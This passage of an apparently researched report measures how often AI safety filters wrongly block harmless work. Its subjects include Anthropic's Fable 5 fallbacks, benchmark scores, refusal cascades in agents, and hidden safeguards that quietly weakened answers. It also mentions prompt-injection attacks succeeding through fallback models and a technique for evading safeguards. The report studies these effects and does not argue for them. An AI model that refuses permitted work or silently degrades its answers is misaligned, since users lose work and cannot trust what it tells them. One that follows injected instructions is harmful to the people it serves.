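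The generator may not explain the difference between 28.4% and 19.4%, because a filter that read only the requests also had different rates for the two models. On the OverBench test set, its rate was 15.9% for GPT-4o and 5.2% for DeepSeek-R1. That filter couldn't have reacted to the answers, so either the requests differed or the measure still included some of the generators' own refusals. The latter is possible because Wang and colleagues removed only uninformative refusals, while the final score also counted replies that declined and suggested something else.

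### When the filter judges the request

An output filter can also raise false alarms because it has learned to base its classification on the request instead of the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing answers with a single blank space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 rated the blank answer 62.9% likely to be safe on average after a safe request, but only 16.4% after an unsafe one. A filter like this would tend to block even a good refusal to an unsafe request.

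*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) traced false alarms to the filter's training data. The filter, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, scores every token of an answer. In its first training set of 478,532 answers, about 98% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well without using later tokens. To expose this, the researchers built 332 pairs of answers to the same request, one that stayed safe and one that turned harmful partway through. The filter flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

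The researchers then made a corrective set of 106,043 answers. In the unsafe answers, they labeled every token before the harm began as safe and every token from there on as unsafe, with extra weight on tokens near the change. About half of the unsafe answers opened with safe text. Every safe answer had an unsafe counterpart on the same topic, which was necessary because relabeling alone had failed in an earlier experiment. There, the researchers relabeled about 19,000 borderline answers as safe, which halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, so the filter missed many more harmful answers.

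Another early attempt gives unusually direct evidence that a filter can react to the generator's style. Lenin and colleagues had different models write the safe and unsafe halves of each pair. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on six public tests rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of the difference between these gains to the filter learning which model had written the text. In the final set, the same model wrote both halves of each pair.

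Corrective training alone made the filter's scores harder to separate with a single threshold, so the released version is an equal average of the original and corrected filters' weights. It raised average F1 from the original's 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives on the six tests from 1,465 to 912. The gain may be somewhat smaller on new text, because the researchers used the filter's errors on those same tests to decide what the corrective set should contain, although they excluded the test answers. The false positive rate fell from 14.1% to 5.4% on XSTest-Resp, but only from 27.7% to 27.0% on Aegis 2.0, a collection from Nvidia.

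Averaging also lost some of what the model had learned from the correction. In an earlier round, the corrected model alone detected 72.6% of the points where an answer turned harmful, while the averaged model detected 47.6%. Average F1, however, rose from 76.3 to 81.0. A company that mainly wants fewer mistakes over whole answers would choose the averaged model, but one that needs to stop harm as it begins might prefer a model closer to the corrected version.

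LLaDA-Guard, the filter described in *Safety Reconstructed*, discourages the same shortcut by scoring text differently. It hides parts of the answer and measures how well a language model can fill them in, first on the assumption that the answer is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is

log p(answer | request, unsafe) − log p(answer | request, safe),

and a positive score means unsafe. Since the request appears on both sides of the comparison, the filter has to find its evidence in the answer. Its calibration error was 8.75 points, compared with 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, and the request influenced its verdicts on answers less.

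### Measuring the two sources on live traffic

A company could distinguish the filter's errors from the generator's with a shadow run like Anthropic's, in which the generator finishes every answer and the filter only records where it would have cut the answer off. Reviewers who couldn't see the filter's flags would then judge the complete answers under the product's rules and note whether the user had asked for any forbidden content. The filter's false alarms are its flags on acceptable answers, while correct flags on content the user didn't request show where the generator drifted.

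Reviewers would also need to apply the filter's own written rules, because a flag can be correct under those rules but wrong under the product's. Markov and colleagues, for instance, built a filter that counts "I will kill you" as violence, though they note that the sentence may be acceptable in fiction. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their filter and judged only 66.6% to be genuine. Wrong labels in the test sets accounted for 19.4% and policy differences for 18.1%, with some errors counted under both. These were benchmark errors, including missed harm, so the percentages can't be applied to live flags. But they suggest that a company that blamed every disagreement on its filter could be wrong about a third of the time.

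A purely random sample would waste most of the reviewers' time, because at the self-harm rate Markov and colleagues found, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four cases. The company should review a larger share of flagged and high-scoring answers, include some random unflagged ones to find harm the filter missed, and weight each group by its true share of traffic.

To measure the effect of a new generator, the company can send the same requests to the old and new models and have reviewers label both sets of answers. The flag-rate formula then divides the change exactly into three parts:

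change in flag rate = Δπ · (TPR − FPR) + π · ΔTPR + (1 − π) · ΔFPR,

where Δ means new minus old, and the terms without Δ are averages of the old and new values. The first part is the change in how often the generator writes something bad. The other two are changes in how well the filter reads it.

Suppose the new generator halves the share of bad answers from 2% to 1%, but the filter is less accurate on its style, so the true positive rate falls from 95% to 90% and the false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. Having fewer bad answers changes the flag rate by about −0.92 percentage points, the lower true positive rate by about −0.08, and the higher false positive rate by about +0.99. The flag rate stays at about 2.4%, so a dashboard would show no change, but false alarms have tripled and the share of flags that are correct has fallen from 79% to 38%.

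Wang and colleagues took a step toward such a split by removing refusals, but they used test sets. Anthropic's shadow run used live traffic, but the refusal rate it measured can't show how many of those refusals would have been mistakes.

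## How often users meet a block and what it costs them

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has the most detailed public record of how often a product's filters stop its users. Anyone can use Fable, which has the full set of classifiers. Mythos is the same underlying model with some of those classifiers switched off, and only vetted organizations can use it. Comparing the two gives a fairly direct measure of what users lose because of the filters.

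### The launch of Fable 5

In its launch post, Anthropic said its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user got a notice. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, according to Anthropic, Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

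Anthropic deliberately set these boundaries wide, especially in biology and chemistry, where most requests to Fable went to Opus 4.8 instead. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because the new model could do useful scientific work. In one test, it outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic later said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

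The blogger Mowshowitz defended this arrangement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the public was never going to get Mythos, so the practical alternative to using Opus 5% of the time was using it all the time. This is a good argument for someone who is occasionally switched to Opus, but a weaker one for a biologist, who would get Opus for nearly every question and so gain little from Fable's release.

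### The safeguards users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that acted on requests about developing frontier language models without notifying the user. They weakened Fable's own answer, by steering the model or changing its prompt, instead of passing the request to Opus. Anthropic reasoned that this would allow narrower targeting and cause few false alarms.

Even when false alarms are rare, a hidden one harms the user more than a visible one. A developer who sees a fallback can rephrase the request, switch models or complain, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may blame their own code or conclude that the model is bad at the task. Outside testers also can't tell whether the answers they are measuring have been weakened. Anthropic would lose the complaints that might show whether its false alarms were rare.

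Anthropic reversed the policy within days, on June 11 according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). A change log in the Fable 5 system card records that these requests now fall back to an Opus model, as requests flagged by the other safeguards do. According to Data Science Dojo, the company said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" by making safeguards invisible. The change did not make the safeguards more accurate, and Tech Jacks Solutions notes that developers still worried about flags on ordinary backend code and on software built around language models.

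The episode shows a problem with judging steering by how many blocks it prevents. An answer weakened by steering doesn't count as a block, so the hidden safeguards would have looked better on that measure than the visible ones that replaced them.

### Why 5% and 0.05% aren't comparable

Anthropic's 5% isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries that its Constitutional Classifiers would have refused in the shadow run of December 2025. The 5% is a share of sessions, and a session counts once no matter how many requests it contains.

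If a filter has a 0.05% chance of flagging each request, independently of the others, it will flag at least one request in 0.5% of sessions with 10 requests and 4.9% of sessions with 100. The same filter could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures if sessions were long enough. Real flags tend to cluster in the same sessions, because a person who asks one question about viruses often asks several more, and this lowers the share of sessions affected.

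The rules also differ. The 0.05% comes from a filter aimed at help with weapons of mass destruction, while Fable's filters covered most of biology and chemistry, along with offensive hacking. Fable's filters also had a wide safety margin, Anthropic's term for a band of requests that are very likely harmless but close enough to dangerous ones that it blocks them. A company can widen or narrow this margin without changing its classifier's accuracy.

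Neither figure measures how many people meet a block. If everyone has 20 sessions a month and 5% of all sessions contain a fallback, a random spread would mean that about 64% of users meet at least one during the month. If the fallbacks all fell on the same people, 5% of users would meet one in every session and the rest would never see one. Fable's rules applied to particular subjects, so its fallbacks were probably concentrated on fewer users than a random spread would produce.

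### What outside testers found

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects results from several organizations that tried to test Fable 5. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which is unsigned, describes a test of the model on 120 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The table compares figures from both with Anthropic's.

| Source | What it counts | Share affected |
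|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one fallback | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in an index of ten tests | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| Unsigned MMLU test | Exam questions, most of them near the filters' subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | Graduate-level science questions | at least 38% |

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that most of the fallbacks in its index came from science questions. It counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers toward Fable's score, and Fable still ranked first with 64.9, about 3.5% above Opus 4.8. Users lost little from the fallbacks on this mix of tasks.

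In tests by Vals AI, another testing firm, Fable's score depended heavily on whether another model answered the blocked requests. This fallback was automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers using the API, the interface for building on a model, had to turn it on or a flagged request came back as a refusal. With the fallback, Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th.

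The difference between those scores, 37.6 percentage points, is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filters must have stopped at least that many, and somewhat more if Opus got some wrong. A student using Anthropic's app would hardly have noticed, because Opus is also good at exam questions. A developer who hadn't turned on the fallback would have found the product useless for much of science. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its tests covered the blocked subjects.

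On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself and 17.6% of those where Opus took over some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so the 5.2-point gap doesn't isolate the fallback's effect on the pass rate. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% when tested separately.

The unsigned MMLU test shows most clearly which subjects were flagged. It used 15 questions from each of eight subjects and ran every question on Opus 4.8 as a control.

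| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Those the filter blocked included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how long muscles take to restore their energy supply after hard exercise. The overall block rate of 36% means little, because more mathematics questions would have lowered it and more biology questions would have raised it. Fifteen questions per subject are also too few to establish that the filter blocks school biology more often than virology. But the test does show that the filter didn't separate schoolwork from specialist research, which fits Anthropic's statement that it had deliberately blocked most biology.

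Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all of its cybersecurity questions, but there were no blocks on the MMLU test. The kind of question may explain the difference, because MMLU covers textbook concepts and Anthropic aimed its filter at practical tasks such as breaking into systems. Purely defensive practical work also triggered the filter. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO, a security magazine, that Fable had passed routine work on detecting and investigating attacks to Opus.

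### Blocks caused by the request

Steering or retraining the generator changes only what it writes, so neither prevents a block that the user's request alone triggers. To predict how much either would help, a company needs to know how many blocks come from requests and how many from answers, but published rates usually combine the two.

Anthropic's biology classifiers fire both when a user asks for a restricted task and when Fable starts to produce a harmful answer. In the MMLU test, however, the model was prompted to reply with only the letter of the correct choice, which could hardly contain dangerous biology. Unless the model's hidden reasoning triggered the filter, the questions caused those 43 blocks, and training the model to give better answers would not have removed them.

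The API gives developers some help in working out whether the request or the model's answer caused a block. According to claudekit, a site that carries notes on the API, a refused request comes back with the name of the classifier that stopped it, and Anthropic doesn't charge for a request refused before any output. The request must have caused a block that early. The cause of a later block is harder to identify, because a classifier that checks the question and answer together may be triggered by either one.

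Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version reports that the model without its extra safeguards rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Most of the interruptions that Fable's users complained about therefore probably came from the filters rather than from the generator's own refusals.

### Changes from July to November

Anthropic suspended both versions of the model on June 12, 2026, after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they returned on July 1 with a new classifier. A technique for evading the safeguards had prompted the export controls, and the new classifier stopped it in over 99% of cases.

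Many users thought the returned model had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that an outside benchmark showed within a day that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. If so, a notice at each fallback didn't stop people from blaming the model. One possible reason, reported by The Batch, is that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch as a separate event in its log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had replied.

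In August, Anthropic released the rewritten biology filter, which had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors and nurses could use it for more clinical questions. The filter still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the fallback model, so professional biologists were still largely unable to use Fable for their work. The biology fallback was now Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

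The 85% is a reduction in biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many fallbacks remained. Its effect on the total depends on the share that biology had caused. If biology accounted for half of all fallbacks, the total fell by about 43%. If it accounted for a fifth, the total fell by 17%.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports Anthropic's claim of 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. According to paddo, Anthropic also expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. These measures differ because interventions include correct flags. If both fell by 60%, either almost all the earlier interventions were false alarms or correct flags fell too. A fall in correct flags is plausible because Anthropic also changed the rules. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for security holes in source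 code, which mostly helps people defend their own software. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need the help.

Anthropic also seems to have changed its definition of a false positive. In August it counted a very low-risk request inside the safety margin as one. The September system card defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". According to the card, Fable 5.1 has a wider margin than before, because the model is better at hacking, and will keep blocking some harmless uses out of caution. Read strictly, the new definition leaves out those deliberate blocks, so the 60% would exclude some of the interruptions that users mind.

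In a more direct test described in the system card, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations from older Claude models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing a known bug or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking and has a narrower margin.

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the next version in November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company says that strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology made it possible to offer Fable to everyone. Organizations that need access to the blocked subjects can apply for Mythos through two verification programs, which Anthropic had recently expanded. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz's review of the new system card, confirms that the two versions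 differ only in their safeguards.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists pausing model launches among the voluntary safety practices that Amodei's essay describes. While a launch is paused, the public can't use the new model at all, and fallback rates don't measure that loss of access.

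### What users lose in a fallback

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so Anthropic's benchmark tables show how much the filters lower its scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The tasks cover computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance. None is about cybersecurity, as paddo points out, but Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened."

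That gap is three or four tasks out of 66. Each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points and the gap would be 1.8 times that, so chance could account for part of it. The footnote is better evidence than the statistics because Anthropic could see which tasks its filters had interrupted.

On two other tests of computer use and office automation, Fable scored zero on every task where the filters intervened. Those zeros overstate the loss for someone whose app switches to Opus, which may still finish the task, but they are accurate for a developer who gets only a refusal.

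In cybersecurity, users lose Fable 5.1's whole advantage over Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's hacking tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic didn't report separate results for Fable 5.1. Anthropic intended this, but the defenders Lee described lose the same ability as the attackers unless they can get access to Mythos.

A fallback can also make the product less safe. An agent that reads web pages and files may come across a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted to make the agent follow their instructions. In one test of Fable 5.1 that paddo describes, the filters sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself, so all the successful ones came through the fallback. In another test, where agents operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks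 involved a fallback.

These results show a weakness in the design, since the requests most likely to be dangerous go to a model with weaker defenses. But they don't prove that Fable would have resisted the attacks that fooled Opus, because the filters send Opus the most suspicious requests, which may also be the most effective attacks.

Anthropic found a similar effect in its general tests of behavior. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, partly because the filters sent some requests to fallback models that answered them, where Mythos would have refused. Anthropic argues that a less capable model can do less damage when it helps. That is reasonable for advanced hacking or biology, where the harm depends on the model's skill, but less so for an agent with access to someone's files.

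### Pictures that never arrive

Image generators show more clearly than text models why a block rate has to be read together with a measure of safety. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, the safeguards blocked most of the sexual prompts but few of the hateful ones. At most 0.5% of the sexual prompts and 0.4% of the hateful ones could have produced an unsafe picture, so the two categories were about equally safe. But users usually got no picture for a sexual prompt and an acceptable one for a hateful prompt.

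OpenAI also measured how often the safeguards on GPT-4o's 2025 image generator blocked acceptable requests. It gave them one score for avoiding unsafe pictures and another for not refusing requests that the rules allow. A system that blocked everything would get a perfect safety score but zero for handling allowed requests.

Google's documentation for its Gemini models lists separate codes for prompts that the filter blocks and pictures that it blocks after the model has made them. A blocked picture takes more of the user's time and gives them less information, because they wait for the picture and never see what was wrong with it. The prompt may not reveal the problem either, since the same prompt can produce a fully clothed person at a beach or an unclothed one. Because the codes are separate, Google can count blocked pictures, which a better generator might prevent, separately from blocked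 prompts.

### Answers that disappear

Text products can block an answer after the user has read part of it. In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, had a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. When he asked about its darkest wishes, the chatbot wrote that it would want to engineer a deadly virus or steal nuclear access codes. A generic error then replaced the message, but Roose had already read it, and he published an account of it.

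The app from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did the same with political subjects. In January 2025, The Guardian reported that a user had asked whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The app began to reason about topics such as the crackdown on protests in Hong Kong, then deleted everything and suggested talking about mathematics, coding and logic instead.

DeepSeek's case also shows which effects come from the filter and which from the model, because the company had released its R1 model for anyone to download. Wired's *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025) compared the official app with copies of R1 running elsewhere. The sudden deletions happened only in DeepSeek's own product, so they came from a filter around the model. But the copies still gave evasive or one-sided answers on some sensitive subjects, because the model had learned to do so in training.

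Deleting text protects little once someone has read it, and it shows the user exactly where the filter rejected the model's output. A product can avoid this by holding back the last few dozen words until a filter has checked them, as CARE does, which adds a short delay. A longer answer can still stop partway through, but the user doesn't see text disappear.

### How people rate a refusal

Benchmarks measure lost answers, but not how people feel about the reply they get instead. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Let Them Down Easy!*, where 480 participants evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. The researchers varied the reason for asking and how the model responded. Some replies were flat refusals, and others complied partly, giving general information without details that someone could act on.

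Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Whether the person had a good or bad reason for asking made hardly any difference. OpenAI's reviewers similarly preferred GPT-5's style of safety training, though they were comparing two trained models, not two styles of reply.

The results suggest that the form of a refusal matters to users as well as its frequency. A plain output filter has little control over the form because it can stop an answer or hand the request to another model, whereas a generator can include some parts of an answer and leave out others. The participants were judging replies in a study, so the results don't show how losing an hour's work to a block affects users. They also don't show that partial answers are safe, which depends on what the answers leave out.

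Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models rarely gave partial answers without being instructed to. Six reward models, the programs that score answers during training, also scored these answers too low. Training a generator with one of these reward models could therefore teach it to avoid the kind of reply that users mind least.

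## How one refusal leads to more

In a refusal cascade, one block or refusal makes others more likely or causes a whole task to fail. Flagged text can stay in the conversation and trigger the filter again. Several filters may check the same work, and a long task gives each one many chances to fire. A generator may also imitate its own earlier refusals, although the evidence for this is much weaker.

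### Flagged text stays in the conversation

A chat product normally sends the generator the earlier conversation along with each new message. A filter that reads the whole conversation processes the flagged passage again on the next turn, even if the user has changed the subject.

To deal with this in Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the app stays on an Opus model for the rest of the conversation after a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user can select Fable again, but this may cause another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation.

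Developers who set up fallback through the API get much the same behavior, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* calls sticky routing. For about an hour, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over. This avoids paying for an attempt that the filter would predictably stop again.

A false alarm affects many more turns if the conversation then stays on the weaker fallback model. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of turns, independently, in conversations of 100 turns. The fallback model would answer 0.05% of turns if each flag affected only its own turn, but about 2.5%, or 50 times as many, if it answered every turn from the first flag onward.

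The user may not have typed the text that triggers the filter, because Fable's checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and search results. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a complaint from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that Claude Code switched to Opus on the first turn of nearly every session, including one where the only input was "hello!". Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, says the names of connected tools and the wording of background instructions can set off the filter. If so, starting a new chat doesn't help, because the same text is included in every session.

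A reply that the filter stops halfway can also leave flagged text behind. If the product shows text as Fable writes it, the fallback model receives the unfinished answer and continues from there. If the product waits for complete answers, the API drops the unfinished one and the fallback model starts again. Either way, the fallback model usually can't read Fable's hidden reasoning, so switching mid-task loses some of the work as well as the stronger model.

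### Several filters in a row

A harmless request may have to pass an input classifier, an output classifier and the generator's own judgment. If each wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they stop about 1.5%.

Opus 5, which takes over Fable's biology requests, has its own classifiers that can trigger another fallback, according to an Anthropic help page. Developers can list up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, supports the same arrangement in its testing software. If every model in the list declines, the tester gets the last model's refusal.

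A fallback model helps less if its filter makes the same mistakes as the first model's filter. Suppose each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one harmless request in 10,000 would get no answer. If the second filter also flagged a fifth of the requests the first one wrongly flagged, one in 500 would get no answer. Some overlap is likely when one company builds both filters to look for similar things.

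Some requests never reach a fallback model. Anthropic recommends no fallback for prompts that its filter classifies as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, so those refusals stand. The API also returns the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or the developer has reached its usage limit. A busy product could therefore refuse more requests even if the classifiers don't change.

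An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, may hand parts of a job to subagents that make their own model calls. A single turn can then produce several refusals. Anthropic warns that the main request's fallback setting doesn't cover calls made from inside a tool. If the developer hasn't planned for a refusal there, one blocked subagent can stop the whole job.

### Many calls in one task

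If a filter blocks each call with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one block in n calls is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Calls in the task | q = 0.05% | q = 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |

Both values of q come from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. They are only illustrations here, because neither test measured the steps of an agent's task. For 99% of 200-call tasks to run without a block, q would have to be about 0.005%, or one call in 20,000.

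Real blocks are not independent of one another. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards it briefly used at Fable 5's launch would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted by Mowshowitz). If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have affected at least 30% of their requests.

Blocks also cluster by type of task. According to *交白卷也排第一* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Fable 5 refused all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program's source code from its compiled version. The filter misclassified this as hacking. Fable completed other coding benchmarks normally. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, found that after Anthropic added safeguards in July, Fable's score on debugging from system logs and similar data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%,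 while its score on connecting software systems fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%.

Because of this clustering, the formula overstates how many tasks will be blocked at least once and understates the risk for tasks on sensitive subjects. Suppose one task in a hundred is on a sensitive subject, and a filter blocks 5% of calls in that task and none in the other 99. The average q is 0.05%, so the formula predicts that 9.5% of 200-call tasks will be blocked at least once. In fact only 1% will be, but that includes nearly every task on the sensitive subject.

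LatchBio, a biology software company, saw this pattern in 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1 on biology tasks. Fable refused all the long tasks and nearly all tasks on biosecurity and drug development. On one set of 100 tasks, it answered seven. But it never refused a task about laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish, and seldom refused to write data-processing code. LatchBio's long tasks were all about biology, so its results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of subject.

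The timing of the refusals suggests that long tasks are also vulnerable because the agent keeps reading new material, any of which might trigger the filter. On the biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost at once, so LatchBio suspects the input classifier. On the other tests, most came after the agent had started, when a block wastes more work. The median run in that group had executed four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, and 40% of these runs had opened a file in a format used for single-cell data.

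The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it instructions and tools. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5, however, refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. A company therefore can't assume that a refusal rate measured in one harness will hold in another.

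### Agents' Last Exam

The most detailed public figures on mid-task switches come from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks. It collects projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer for up to five hours, and in most cases a program then checks the finished files. The public set has 152 tasks.

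Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and Opus 4.8 took over mid-task. The filters flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology.

| Tasks | Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without a switch | Fable 5 | 22.8% |
| Diverted | Opus 4.8 for some or all of the work | 17.6% |
| All | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 combined | 22.0% |
| All | Opus 4.8 alone | 15.8% |

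These figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest had 22.8%, the combined rate would be 21.0%. Repeated runs may explain the difference. 机器之心 quotes a leaderboard note that the evaluators reran blocked tasks until they went through, so a task could count as refused in one run and completed in another.

The gap between the first two rows could mean that the diverted tasks were harder, but GPT-5.5's results suggest otherwise. Running in OpenAI's Codex harness, it passed 24.0% of all tasks and 23.8% of what appear to be the tasks that Fable completed by itself. If so, GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the diverted tasks, although Claude models may still have found them harder. With only about 53 diverted tasks, the 5.2-point gap also has a standard error of nearly seven points, so chance could easily account for it.

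The value of having a fallback is clearer. If each diverted task had ended in a refusal, the overall pass rate would have been about 65% of 22.8%, or 14.8%. Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8%, so without a fallback, someone with this mix of tasks would have done slightly better using the weaker model from the start.

### Do models imitate their own refusals?

A language model tends to continue patterns in its context, so it might refuse again if that context includes one of its own refusals. Sinha and colleagues found something similar with arithmetic mistakes, but few experiments have tested this with refusals.

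In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), an automated attacker spent five turns per conversation trying to get harmful answers from six models in seven languages. It succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations on average, but in only 6.64% of those where the model had refused the first request. The paper attributes this difference to the refusal staying in the context. However, the models probably refused first requests that were more obviously harmful, and they might have resisted those attacks anyway.

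*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for this by giving nine models the same 60 small requests, both on their own and after the model had refused a larger request on another topic. The unrelated refusal made seven models less likely to comply and the two largest Opus models more likely.

But other results from the same experiment count against imitation as the main cause. All nine models also became less likely to comply after answering a harmless question. Every model complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after either of the other two openings. If models were just copying their refusals, a refusal on the same subject should have lowered compliance most. The experiment didn't test a harmless question on an unrelated topic, so it can't separate the effect of a refusal from that of a change of subject.

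Longer conversations don't consistently produce more refusals either. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested for needless refusals in 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, with up to four of the model's previous responses visible to it. For DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2-VL, the rate of full refusals was about the same as in shorter tests or slightly lower. The rate rose sharply for another model, an increase the paper attributes to the kinds of scenario in the test.

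*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single requests with multi-step agent tasks on eight models. Four refused more often in the multi-step version and four less often, with an average difference of 6.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence about whether one mistaken refusal causes the next through imitation, because the multi-step test counted tasks that ended in a refusal, so the model had no later turn in which to refuse again.

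A developer can avoid much of this risk with a separate filter, which can block an output without adding a refusal to the generator's context. When the generator itself refuses, the refusal normally stays in the conversation.

### Stopping a cascade

Editing the flagged message can remove the trigger. Anthropic says this often helps but gives no success rate. Sticky routing relies on a fingerprint of the earlier conversation, so changing the message should also let the API try Fable again. Editing helps less when the trigger is in a background instruction that the user can't see. In LatchBio's tests, the trigger was probably often the data itself, which the user can't remove if the agent needs to analyze it.

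Resampling before showing a block helps only if the first block was random. In a 200-call task with q = 0.38%, allowing one retry after each block cuts the chance that the task fails from 53% to 0.3% if every block is random, but only to 50% if nine in ten blocked calls would fail every time. Anthropic tells developers that sending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal, which suggests that most blocks are not random. Retries can also cost money, because Anthropic now charges for some requests that its filters stop before any output, including those flagged for biology. The charge is meant to discourage people from probing the safeguards at scale.

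The reason code the API returns with a block helps a developer choose what to do next. If the flag is for biology, the developer can try another model. If it is for extracting the model's reasoning, Anthropic advises changing the prompt. The cause may be a single instruction in a tool's description for the model to write out its thoughts, and removing it could prevent the same refusal in every later session. But the code doesn't show which passage caused the block, and it is sometimes empty. The API also returns a refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

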